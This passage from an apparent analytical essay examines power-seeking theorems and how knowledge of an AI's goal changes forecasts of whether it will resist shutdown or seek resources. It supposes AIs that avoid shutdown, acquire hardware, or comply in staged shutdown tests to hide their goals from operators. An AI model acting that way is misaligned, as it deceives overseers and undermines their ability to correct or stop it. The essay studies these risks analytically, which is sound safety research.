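| Goal is S or A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
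| Goal is B or C | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average after the test | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The test leaves the total unchanged on average, but it raises the expected value of her best single plan by 0.25 and lowers the expected value of reward information by the same amount. If the test revealed the goal completely, the best plan would have an average value of 0.75 and reward information would have a value of 0. No evidence about the goal can be expected to lower the value of her best plan and raise that of reward information, because seeing evidence before writing a plan can't make her best plan worse on average. A particular result can do this, though. If she has a credence of 0.7 in S and learns that the goal is not S, the value of reward information rises from 0.2 to 2/3, because she now knows that a good plan exists but not which one it is.

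The general rule about expected credences is standard probability theory. Yudkowsky (2007) named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and many AI safety researchers know it by that name. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, calls it the reflection principle. To show what goes wrong when people break the rule, Yudkowsky uses the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers treated a bad life as evidence of guilt, but they treated a good life as evidence of guilt too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous.

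Someone who forecasts power-seeking could make the same mistake. Suppose the operators stage a fake shutdown to see what the AI does. If it resists, the forecaster concludes that it will resist a real shutdown. If it complies, she may suspect that it has seen through the test and is hiding its goal. Her suspicion can be reasonable, but compliance and resistance can't both raise her forecast that the AI will resist a real shutdown. Suppose an AI with goal S always complies in the test, while an AI with any other goal complies half the time to mislead the operators. The chance of compliance is then 5/8. Compliance lowers her forecast from 0.75 to 0.6 and resistance raises it to 1, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.75. If she thought that every AI would comply, compliance would leave her forecast at 0.75, so the test would be useless and compliance still wouldn't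 be evidence of a hidden goal.

So the observer cannot expect in advance that learning the AI's goal will lower her forecast. It may do so, but if she thinks it will on average, her present forecast is too high given her own credences, and she should lower it now. This matters when critics object that we predict power-seeking only because we don't know what the AI wants, and that the prediction will go away when we find out. For the objection to work, they have to give her a reason to change her credences about the goal, and pointing out that she is uncertain does not do that.

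The forecaster can still predict the likely direction of the change. Before she learns the goal, there is a 3/4 chance that her forecast will rise by 1/4 and a 1/4 chance that it will fall by 3/4. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes the same pattern of a likely small rise and a less likely large fall in people's credences about an AI catastrophe. In one of his examples, a person is 80% likely to become more worried after seeing the next powerful model, but his expected credence stays the same because he would become much less worried if the model were unimpressive.

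Carlsmith also points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise your average future credence would be higher than your present one, even if it fell to zero in all other cases. The observer's credence that the AI will accept shutdown is 1/4, so she can think it at most 50% likely that this credence will ever reach 1/2. The test that separates S and A from B and C reaches this limit exactly, since it has an even chance of doubling her credence and otherwise reduces it to zero. A developer contradicts himself if he says that there is a 1/4 chance that the AI will accept shutdown, but that further study will very probably show that it will.

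Studying the goal is still useful. In the fake shutdown test, the average forecast after the test rises to 0.8 if the AI's goal favours staying on and falls to 0.6 if its goal is S. Either way the evidence moves her towards the truth on average, but the average over both cases is still 0.75 because she doesn't yet know which case she is in. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with a model whose starting probability is 0.5. On average, that probability rises to 0.6 if the model is true and drops to 0.4 if it is false.

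### When the credences are wrong

These averages all use the observer's own credences. Someone with different credences will expect the evidence to move the observer's forecast, and may be right. For example, Thorstad thinks a superintelligent AI could reliably conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data were far from perfect. Suppose a second observer finds this convincing and gives goal S a credence of 3/4 and each of the other goals 1/12. His forecast that the AI will stay on is then 1/4.

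Both now wait for the test that separates S and A from B and C. He gives a result of S or A a probability of 5/6, so he expects her forecast to fall, on average, from 0.75 to about 0.58. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so she expects his to rise, on average, from 0.25 to 0.55. Each expects no change in their own forecast. *Information Validates the Prior* (*American Economic Review: Insights*) presents a general theorem of this kind. Under certain conditions, a person expects more informative evidence to bring another person's average estimate closer to her own prior estimate. So when two people disagree about an AI's goal, both can confidently predict that the evidence will move the other toward their own view, and neither prediction is evidence about who is right.

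The conservation result is therefore a poor guide to what will happen if the observer's credences are badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match actual frequencies. Suppose that nine out of ten AIs of the kind she studies have goal S. Each time she learns the goal of one of them, her forecast goes to 0 or 1, and over many AIs these forecasts will average 0.1, far below the 0.75 she started with. She couldn't have detected the error from her calculation, because it assumed the same wrong credences.

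She can notice the error if she keeps a record. If she treats the goals of ten AIs as independent and gives S a credence of 1/4 each time, the probability that all ten have goal S is less than one in a million. If all ten turn out to have it, she should conclude that she was wrong about the training process and change her forecast for the eleventh AI before learning anything else about it. Carlsmith similarly treats it as a red flag if people who think a catastrophe unlikely keep becoming more worried, though he thinks some reasonable views predict rising worry for a while.

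Small errors in her credences have only a limited effect on the forecast. The total variation distance between two sets of credences over a finite list of goals is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Turner proves that optimality probability can't differ by more than this distance, and that POWER can't either if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Moving from equal credences to 0.7 on either A or S is a distance of 0.45. The move to A changes the forecast by only 0.15, but the move to S changes it by the full 0.45, because all the credence added to S comes from goals that favour staying on.

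There is no similar protection against small errors about the goal itself. Turner gives an example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single goal. Each goal gives a tiny reward to one state, but the rewarded state differs between them. The rewards under the two goals are almost the same, yet an action's probability of being optimal can be 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. In the shutdown example, suppose the observer is sure that a very patient AI values A at 0.51, S at 0.50 and everything else at 0, so she assigns probability 1 to its staying on. If the true value of S is 0.52, the AI will accept shutdown. The error changes the POWER of S by only 0.02 and does not change the POWER of On. When two options are nearly tied, she should therefore spread her credence over the values that the goal might plausibly give them, even if she is fairly sure what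 the AI cares about.

The conservation result also applies only to a fixed claim, such as that this AI, as it is now, would stay on. People who learn the AI's goal may change the AI or discard it. Suppose the developers will run the test that separates S and A from B and C, and will deploy the AI only if its goal is S or A. The forecast for a deployed AI is then 1/2, while the forecast for an AI that has not yet been tested is still 3/4. The two differ because the developers act on the test result. An observer who knows their policy can use 1/2 for deployed AIs before anyone runs the test.

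## Applying theorems about most goals when something is known of the goal

An observer who is certain that the AI's goal is S should forecast that it will accept shutdown. A theorem about what is best for most goals still holds in this case, even though only one goal now matters to her forecast. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not hinge on" uncertainty about the goal, and that they also hold when we know which reward function the AI will optimise. This doesn't conflict with her forecast, because "most" refers to a count of goals, which doesn't depend on her credences.

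### Swapping rewards and counting votes

To make the count, Turner and colleagues start from any goal and swap which states receive which rewards. The goals they can produce in this way, together with the original, are its orbit. If they start from goal S, swapping rewards among the end states produces goals A, B and C and nothing else, so the orbit is the four goals of the running example. (A full orbit would also move rewards to the states the AI passes through on its way, which the example leaves out.)

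Turner and colleagues then imagine that each goal in the orbit votes for the action that best achieves it, abstaining if there is a tie. In the running example, three goals vote for staying on and one votes for shutdown.

Goals with more detail have larger orbits. If a goal gives each of the four end states a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards. State S gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, which is again a ratio of three to one. A goal that values S and A equally and the other two states not at all has an orbit of six. In the three members that value S and one other state, staying on and shutting down are equally good. In the other three, staying on is better.

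The swap argument gives a result without listing the whole orbit. Take any goal in the orbit that makes shutdown optimal, and swap the rewards of S and A. State A now has the highest reward, so the new goal makes staying on optimal. Different shutdown goals produce different new goals, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original. Staying on is therefore optimal for at least as many goals in the orbit as shutdown is. The original paper's use of "most" requires only this, so the "majority" may be exactly half.

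*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened this result. In the running example, we can also swap S with B or C. The three swaps never produce the same goal, because each puts the highest reward in a different state, so every shutdown goal has three counterparts that favour staying on. In general, suppose that n swaps each turn any shutdown goal into one that favours staying on, that the new goals all belong to the set under consideration, and that no two of them are the same. Then at least n times as many goals in the orbit favour staying on as favour shutdown. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the orbit favour staying on.

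Turner and Tadepalli also show that the decision-maker doesn't have to be optimal, or even have a goal. It only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that rearranging its settings can change its decision in the required way. One of their examples is a Pac-Man player whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. The player runs into a ghost if the number is 1 and survives with any of the other five. A player that runs into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

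The count depends on what the swaps rearrange. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose four lead to death. If the player's goal attaches rewards to the opening actions, the best action is fatal four times out of five. If the goal attaches rewards to what happens later, the one action that keeps the player alive is best for most goals. An observer who learns only whether the goal concerns opening actions or later events may therefore have to reverse her prediction.

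### What the vote tells an observer who knows the goal

Turner and colleagues apply the same swaps to an observer's credences. If she is certain that the goal is S, the orbit of her credences consists of certainty that the goal is S, certainty that it is A, certainty that it is B and certainty that it is C. Each of these sets of credences counts in favor of the action that is more likely to be best under it.

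| Observer's credences | Members of the orbit | Votes for staying on | Her own forecast of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each goal | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on S, 0.1 on each other goal | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 on S | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 on A | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If her credences are equal, swapping the end states doesn't change them, so they are the only member of the orbit. The theorem then implies that, on her forecast, staying on is at least as likely to be best as shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove the same for any distribution that draws each state's reward independently and in the same way. Once her credences favour one state over another, the orbit has several members, and the theorem doesn't identify which of them is hers.

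The last two rows have the same vote but opposite forecasts. The theorem holds for every set of credences, so no discovery about the goal could refute it, and she can't use the vote to tell an AI with goal S from one with goal A.

Someone who knows the AI's goal can still use a theorem about most goals to judge how easily a different goal would change the AI's behaviour. Suppose the AI can end in shutdown (S) or in one of three states where it stays on, one of which is A. If S has the highest reward, the AI accepts shutdown, but swapping S's reward with that of any other state makes it stay on. If A has the highest reward, the AI stays on, and only one of the three possible swaps, the one with S, makes it accept shutdown. In this sense, accepting shutdown is the more fragile behaviour. This matters to developers who have not settled on a goal, or who think they may have written it down wrongly.

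In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described such a swap in Pac-Man. If we swap the reward for dying to ghosts with the reward for dying on level 53, an agent that likes dying to ghosts becomes one that likes staying alive. He also said that it is trivial to write a goal that rewards only death, and that the best plan for that goal is to die immediately. So he did not claim that the theorem should be trusted over what we know about a particular goal.

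Turner and Tadepalli make a related distinction between a training process, which can be retargetable, and the agent it produces, which can seek power. Suppose developers reward an agent in Montezuma's Revenge only for being at the starting point. Any reasonable training process will produce an agent that stays there. If they move the reward to the end of the game, a strong process will produce an agent that plays the game through, but a weak one won't. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training processes tend to be more retargetable, so power-seeking should become more common across the possible reward settings as training improves. But the developers choose only one setting, and an observer who knows that setting and the resulting agent doesn't need this tendency to judge whether the agent will seek power.

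### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that talk of permuted goals is "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2, two states in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the valued states on the right, the agent goes right, and a similar swap with a state on the left sends it left. But the agent acts on the values it has, and these other value functions give it no reason to do anything else.

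Thorstad thinks the theorem is more naturally read as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that favours shutdown could easily have had one of the permuted value functions instead, so if people train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. He replies with an example. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber. He could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 favour a crime. Yet he doesn't think he could easily have had any of those 18 value functions, and adding more crimes to the list hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

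We can put the disagreement into numbers by asking how much less likely a goal becomes when we swap its rewards. Suppose every shutdown goal has n counterparts that favour staying on, as in the theorem, and the observer thinks each counterpart is at least 1/k times as likely as the original. Her total credence in goals that favour staying on is then at least n/k times her credence in shutdown goals. Leaving ties aside, her forecast that the AI will stay on is at least

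n/(n + k).

If swapping makes no difference to a goal's likelihood, k is 1. In the running example n is 3, so the formula gives the original forecast of 3/4. The second observer in the previous section, whom Thorstad had convinced, gave goal S a credence of 3/4 and each of the others 1/12. For him k is 9, so the formula gives 3/12, or 1/4, which matches his forecast. The two observers can both accept the whole theorem, because they differ only about k.

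In the street example, k is enormous. If k is a million, going from one possible crime to three raises the minimum chance of a criminal value function from about one in a million to about three in a million. Even this small rise depends on each new crime adding its own chance of a corrupted upbringing. Suppose instead that a person has a fixed 1% chance of turning out badly, and that the possible crimes share this 1%. Adding crimes then makes each one less likely and leaves the total at 1%.

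Much of the dispute about AI depends on which of these descriptions fits training better. If errors in training can attach an AI's strongest preference to almost any outcome, then more possible outcomes mean more ways to go wrong. But the number of possible outcomes has little effect on the chance of failure if training either succeeds or fails at teaching the AI roughly what people want. Thorstad favours the second description because he expects a superintelligent AI to be good at learning values. The theorem can't show which description is right because, as he notes, its model includes neither learning nor training.

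### Can designers pick a safe goal?

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They reply that even designers who try to choose a good goal may find it hard to specify a member of the orbit that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, made a similar complaint about an older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. That model divides the universe into regions and gives each a weight that sets how much the agent cares about it. If the region where humans live has a low weight, the agent takes its resources for use elsewhere. Thorstad points out that the designers presumably set the weights and could easily give the human region a large one, so that resources would flow into it.

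Benson-Tilsen and Soares had observed, however, that a large weight on the human region doesn't make the agent leave humans alone. The agent rearranges the region to suit its own goal, which may differ from theirs. Such a weight is easy to specify, but the agent would also need the right goal for that region.

The running example also makes a safe goal look easier to write than it is. Goal S is simple, but an AI with goal S is useless because it shuts down at the first opportunity. People want an AI that works until they ask it to stop, so its goal has to give weight to both working and stopping. In the interview, Turner said that almost every real-world objective would lead to very bad results if an AI maximised it competently. In his thesis, he gives Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that turns the Earth into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. He considers the objection that no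 designer would choose so narrow an objective, and answers that the vast majority of formal objectives would lead to much the same outcome.

This is again a claim about most objectives, and designers don't choose at random. The reply supports a forecast only if there is evidence that designers tend to fail to specify the objective they intend, and that their errors tend to favour staying on. Some errors plausibly do, since a designer who forgets to mention shutdown leaves the AI to weigh it against finishing the task. Not every such error would be harmful. Turner and Tadepalli would want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation if that served human interests.

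### What training leaves open

Developers usually shape an AI's goal through training, so an observer may know a lot about how the AI behaves in training situations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study what such an observer can predict about the AI's behavior in a new situation.

A goal is training-compatible if the AI's behaviour in training was the best behaviour for that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

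Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the AI visited in training and those it did not. They put the AI in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. The shutdown state and every state the AI can reach by staying on are also new. We can adapt the running example by supposing that an AI that stays on can settle in any of nine end states instead of three, and that all nine are new.

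Their model treats shutdown differently from the running example. The AI collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas it can collect the reward for some other states again and again. To compare the two, Krakovna and Kramar count the visits the AI can expect to make to a state, with later visits counting for less. If the discount rate is 0.9 and the AI reaches end state A on its second step and then stays there, the visit count is

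0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

A state is suitable for the argument if the AI can be sure of reaching it, can keep returning to it, and has a visit count above 1 for it.

The proof applies the swap argument to these states. Suppose shutdown is best for some training-compatible goal. Going to A would earn at least 9 times the reward of A, because no reward along the way is negative. Shutdown must earn at least as much in a single visit, so (leaving ties aside) the reward for shutdown is higher than the reward for A. If the two rewards are swapped, the AI can collect the higher one 9 times by going to A or the lower one once by shutting down, so it does better to stay on.

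The new goal is still training-compatible, since the AI visited neither state in training. The same swap works for the other eight end states, and the resulting goals are all different because each puts the high reward in a different state. Each training-compatible goal that favours shutdown therefore has nine training-compatible counterparts that favour staying on. With n suitable states, the share of goals that favour staying on is at least n/(n + 1), which here is 90%.

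This minimum holds however much the observer knows about the states the AI visited in training. Suppose the AI visited a hundred states, and the observer learns exactly how much it values each one. She has then ruled out nearly all the goals she started with. But every remaining goal still has all its counterparts, because the swaps involve only states she has learned nothing about.

The share is exactly 90% for goals that value just one of the ten states (shutdown and the nine end states), but it can be much higher for other goals. If the ten states have independent uniform rewards, and nothing else the AI can reach has any value, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than 9 times the largest of the other nine. The chance of this is about one in four billion. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as in the running example, the chance would be one in ten for a very patient AI.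 Giving the shutdown reward only once therefore has a large effect in this model, though the 90% minimum barely reflects it.

One step in Krakovna and Kramar's proof needs more care. They say that changing the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal training-compatible because it doesn't change the rewards the AI received in training. This holds if the AI could not have reached those states from the ones it visited. If it could have reached them, knew how and chose not to, its choice is some evidence that it doesn't value them highly. Giving one of them a very high reward could then produce a goal for which the AI's behaviour in training was not optimal.

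### Where the argument needs its assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the AI learns a goal and that there are finitely many states and actions. They also assume that training draws the goal uniformly from the training-compatible ones, that no reward is negative, that the AI is patient, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Without the uniform draw, 90% is a share of goals and not yet a probability. If training makes each shutdown goal 81 times as likely as each of its counterparts, then k is 81 and the forecast can be as low as 9/(9 + 81), or 10%. Real training probably isn't uniform. Researchers trained one network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended to head for that corner and look for the cheese once there. This would have been very unlikely under a uniform draw, because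 most goals that fit the training attach rewards to arbitrary squares elsewhere. Defenders of the theorem reply that they meant to predict only that an AI will avoid shutdown, not where it will go. Within limits, this seems a good reply, because an uneven draw brings the forecast below 90% only if it favours shutdown goals over their counterparts, and a preference for one corner of a maze doesn't do that.

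Negative rewards can make an AI accept shutdown even if shutdown has the lowest reward of any state. Suppose each of the nine end states has a reward of −1 and shutdown has a reward of −2. The AI's total reward is −9 if it stays on and −2 if it shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, the total for shutting down rises to −1, and the total for staying on is still at most −9. The swap no longer changes the decision, because every further step adds a negative reward and shutdown prevents further steps.

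If the AI is impatient, swapping the rewards may not stop it from shutting down. With a discount rate of 1/3, the visit count for A is only 1/2. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 4, A has a reward of 3, and everything else has a reward of 0. Shutdown earns 4 and going to A earns 1.5. After the swap, shutdown earns 3 and going to A earns 2, so the AI shuts down either way. The visit count here exceeds 1 only if the discount rate is above 1/2. In a more varied environment, some states take longer to reach or revisit than others, so the number of suitable states grows as the AI becomes more patient.

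If the AI can get back to states it visited in training, those states no longer count towards n, since changing their rewards could produce a goal that doesn't fit the training. Unseen end states still count, but if the AI had seen all nine in training, n would be 0 and the theorem would give no minimum. If the observer knew from training that the AI valued A at 1 and that no state was worth more than 1, she could still be sure it would stay on, because nine visits to A are worth more than shutdown could be. If she knew instead that all nine states were worthless to it, she should expect it to accept shutdown as soon as shutdown had any value.

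### Which discoveries affect the choice

The observer can also use the swap argument to test whether a discovery affects the forecast. She takes a goal that favours shutdown and that she still thinks possible, swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a suitable state, and checks whether the new goal is also still possible and how much less likely it is than the original. She repeats this for the other suitable states. In effect, she finds the odds for her update by comparing goals in pairs. The table applies the test to the example with nine end states and a discount rate of 0.9, starting from a uniform draw and ignoring ties.

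| What the observer learns | What happens to the swapped goals | Minimum forecast of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of every state visited in training | All nine remain, equally likely | 90% |
| The AI places no value on A | The swap with A is ruled out | 8/9, or about 89% |
| Training makes each shutdown goal 9 times as likely as each counterpart | All nine remain, each a ninth as likely | 50% |
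| The AI values shutdown more than 10 times as much as any other state it can reach | All nine are ruled out | None: it accepts shutdown |
| The AI places no value on shutdown | No shutdown goals are left to swap | 100% |

The first discovery could take years of work, while the last two could each be stated in a single sentence, so the amount the observer has learned doesn't reliably indicate how much her forecast should change. Her forecast may also rise above the minimum while the minimum stays the same.

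The more patient the AI is, the more it must value shutdown over the other states to accept it. The factor of 10 in the table is the visit count of 9 for an end state plus one visit to the state the AI passes through on the way. Suppose the observer learns that shutdown is worth 20 to the AI, that the state in between is worth nothing, and that nothing else it can reach is worth more than 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying on earns at most 9, so the AI accepts shutdown. With a discount rate of 0.99, the visit count rises to 99, and an AI that values A at 1 will stay on. So in this model, the observer can't forecast whether an AI will accept shutdown just from knowing that it values shutdown most, and also needs to know its discount rate.

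Developers could try to produce the right kind of knowledge by including shutdown in training. If they often shut the AI down and reward it for complying, shutdown is no longer an unseen state. Swapping shutdown's reward may then produce a goal that doesn't fit the training, so the 90% minimum no longer follows. This works only if the AI treats a real shutdown as the same outcome as the ones in training. In training, the CoinRun agent reached the coin in every level it completed, but it learned to pursue the end of the level. An AI that always complied in training may likewise value something that accompanied complying, such as the developers' approval, and a real shutdown may not provide it.

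## Finding predictions that hold for every goal still possible

In the example with nine end states, a single discovery about the AI's goal could lower a forecast from at least 90% to 0. To make a forecast that no such discovery can overturn, an observer has to check each possible goal. If every goal to which she gives positive credence favours the predicted choice, her forecast is 1, and it stays at 1 as she rules goals out. But if even one of them favours a different choice, she might learn that the AI has that goal, and her forecast would fall to 0.

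A forecast therefore holds under all further narrowing only if no goal with positive credence reverses it. The forecast of 3/4 in the running example fails this test because goal S reverses it. If she spreads her credence over a continuous range of goals, any single goal has probability zero, so the test applies to groups of goals with positive probability.

Sometimes she can apply the test without listing any goals, because one option is so much stronger than another that no goal could favour the weaker one. Tarsney works out when this happens.

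### Positions as sets of lotteries

Tarsney represents an AI's situation as a decision tree. The AI picks a branch at each choice node, the branch taken at each chance node is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the AI does at every choice node, so it determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. At any position in the tree, the AI has one lottery available for each strategy it could follow from there. Since the AI maximises expected utility, the position is worth as much to it as the best of these lotteries.

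In the running example, an AI that accepts shutdown can get only one lottery, S for certain. If it stays on, it can get any lottery over A, B and C, because it can also choose among them at random.

Tarsney defines four ways one position can give an agent more power than another. For each, he proves how an agent with a randomly drawn goal would choose between the two positions if it tosses a coin whenever they are equally good. His results hold for every distribution of goals that meets his three conditions for ignorance.

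| Relation | What the stronger position offers | A random agent's choice | Can a goal favour the weaker position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | More likely to be the stronger | No, but the AI may be indifferent |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and every slight variation on each | The stronger, with probability 1 | No |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as for inclusion, once some outcomes are swapped | At least as likely to be the stronger | Yes |
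| Permuted interiority | The same as for interiority, once some outcomes are swapped | More likely to be the stronger | Yes |

### When the stronger position offers everything the weaker one does

Suppose we change the running example so that an AI that stays on can still choose S later. Staying on then offers every lottery that accepting shutdown offers, and many more, so no goal can make accepting shutdown the better choice. This doesn't depend on the observer's credences, so it holds however much she learns.

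The AI may still not stay on, because an AI with goal S is indifferent between staying on and shutting down. Tarsney's model includes no penalty for delay. If the observer gives the four goals equal credence, her forecast that the AI will stay on is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, where the 1/8 comes from the coin toss under goal S. If she becomes certain of goal S, the forecast falls to 1/2.

Tarsney's proof uses the observer's ignorance only in the step showing that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. For any lottery that only the larger set offers, an agent with some possible goal would prefer it to everything in the smaller set. Agents with slightly different goals would too, and an observer who rules nothing out must give this group of goals some credence, but an observer who knows the goal may have ruled out the whole group.

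Interiority removes the possibility of indifference. Suppose the AI can't guarantee any of the four outcomes. With its present computing hardware, it can give one outcome of its choice a probability of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for each of the others. With more hardware, it can give its chosen outcome 0.7 and leave 0.1 for each of the others. Let M be the utility of its favourite outcome and m the average utility of all four. The two positions are worth

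present hardware: 0.8m + 0.2M

more hardware: 0.4m + 0.6M.

The AI gains 0.4 × (M − m) from the extra hardware. This is positive for every goal except one that values all four outcomes equally, so learning the goal can change the size of the gain but not its direction. Tarsney's general proof uses the same idea. He takes the AI's best lottery in the weaker position and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Interiority guarantees that the stronger position offers the resulting lottery.

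Even an AI with goal S wants the hardware here, because it raises the chance of S from 0.4 to 0.7. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an advanced AI the goal of being shut down, and raises a similar worry that the AI might make major changes in the world to keep its shutdown plan from failing. An observer who learns that an AI wants to be shut down can therefore drop the forecast that it will resist shutdown, but not the forecast that it will seek resources.

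The forecast also holds if trying to get the hardware carries a small risk, with probability p, of ending in one particular outcome instead. The goal that least favours taking this risk values that outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. An AI with this goal has an expected value of 0.8 now and would have 0.9 with more hardware, so it will try if 0.9 × (1 − p) is more than 0.8, or p is below 1/9. Every AI that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will also try at that level of risk, but if p is higher, the observer needs to know something about the goal to predict what the AI will do. For example, an AI that values only one of the other outcomes would accept a risk of up to 3/7.

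Tarsney thinks several items on Bostrom's list roughly fit these two relations. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival is at least as good for every goal. He adds that most real choices involve tradeoffs, so real options will rarely if ever fit either relation exactly. The argument about survival also assumes that the AI is indifferent between being destroyed and surviving idly. Under goal S in the original running example, the two differ in value, so the argument fails there.

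### Single acts and sets of future choices

Gallow's Proposition 1 seems to rule out predictions that hold for every goal. It concerns one-off acts, after which the AI has nothing more to decide. If two such acts have different expected consequences, each is more rational than the other under infinitely many desires.

The proof constructs one desire that favors the first act and another that favors the second. If the acts have different expected consequences, some set of possible worlds is more likely under the first act than under the second. An AI that values every world in that set at 1 and every other world at 0 will prefer the first act. The same construction works for the second act. (Gallow gets infinitely many desires by replacing 1 and 0 with any other two numbers in the same order, but these all represent the same preferences in different units. If there are at least three worlds,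 slight changes to their individual values give infinitely many different preferences.) So if an observer has ruled out no desires, no forecast about two such acts passes the test.

This doesn't contradict the hardware example. Gallow's proof keeps the consequences of each act fixed while it varies the desires, but the consequences of getting more hardware depend on the AI's goal, because the AI would use the hardware to bring about whichever of S or A it wants. If the AI had to commit beforehand to using the new hardware for A, getting it would be a one-off act. The forecast would then reverse if the AI's goal were S, because it would have a 0.1 chance of S with the new hardware and a 0.4 chance without it. More hardware is better for every goal only if the AI can decide later how to use it.

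One of Gallow's examples shows the same contrast. For each possible world, an AI has one act that is certain to bring that world about. It also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. Whichever certain act we pick, some desires make the uncertain act better than that one. But no desires make the uncertain act better than all the certain acts, because one of those is certain to bring about the world the AI wants most.

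That example treats a world as the same whichever act produced it. But Gallow usually lets worlds include the AI's own choices, and then no two acts can lead to the same world. An AI might then pick the uncertain act because it prefers not to know what the future holds. Gallow proves that in such a decision each available act is best for infinitely many desires.

Positions reached by different acts then have no lotteries in common, so inclusion and interiority never hold between them. To forecast that the AI will get the hardware whatever its goal, the observer must have ruled out goals that give much weight to the act of getting it. This requires some knowledge about the goal, though much less than knowing what the goal is.

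### Comparisons that rest on symmetry

In the original running example, staying on does not offer S, but swapping S and A turns "S for certain" into "A for certain", which staying on does offer. The two positions are therefore related by permuted inclusion. Tarsney's proof depends on his symmetry condition, which makes the AI equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a swapped copy of that set. The AI is then at least as likely to choose a position that offers the swapped copy and more as one that offers only the original set. This argument no longer applies once an observer has reason to think the AI values S more than A.

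Even complete ignorance may not make the larger set more likely. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C.

- One option gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6.
- The other option lets the AI choose between two lotteries. One gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and the other gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6.

Swapping A and B turns the first option's only lottery into one of the second option's two, so the second option counts as more powerful. But an AI will take the first option if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, and these preferences are equally likely. The second option's extra lottery helps only those AIs that would have taken that option without it.

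Permuted interiority makes the stronger position more likely. If a goal values the weaker set and its swapped copy almost equally, the AI can do slightly better in the stronger position than with either. Some goals that slightly favour the weaker set over its copy therefore still favour the stronger position.

Knowledge of the goal can nonetheless reverse the forecast. Suppose that accepting shutdown leads to S with a probability of 0.7 and to A, B and C with 0.1 each, because the operators may restart the AI for other work. Suppose that an AI that stays on can bring about any lottery in which S has a probability of at most 0.2. If we swap S and A, the shutdown lottery falls inside this set with room to spare, so permuted interiority holds. An AI with goal A, B or C stays on, but an AI with goal S accepts shutdown, because a 0.7 chance of S is better than 0.2. (Tarsney's own example of a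 reversal doesn't quite fit his definition. Its stronger position offers only mixtures of two outcomes, and these form a line, which has no interior.)

### Knowing the shape of a goal but not its content

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about the AI's goal, any ranking of all positions will give the wrong forecast for some pair under some distribution of goals consistent with his three conditions.

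His proof compares two kinds of control over four outcomes. An AI that chooses "remove" can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. An AI that chooses "boost" can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

| Goal | Value of removing | Value of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Two outcomes worth 1, two worth 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
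| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if it finds most nearly as bad as possible. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants protection from a few bad outcomes, so it removes them. A hard-to-please agent wants to make a few good outcomes more likely, so it boosts them. An observer could be almost certain that the AI is of one kind without favouring any outcome over another, so her credences would still satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions.

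For goals of any other kind, a short calculation gives the rule. Put the AI's four utilities in order. Removing is worth more than boosting by one sixth of

(the sum of the two middle utilities) − (the sum of the highest and the lowest).

The AI removes if its two middle outcomes are, on average, closer to the best than to the worst, and boosts if they are closer to the worst.

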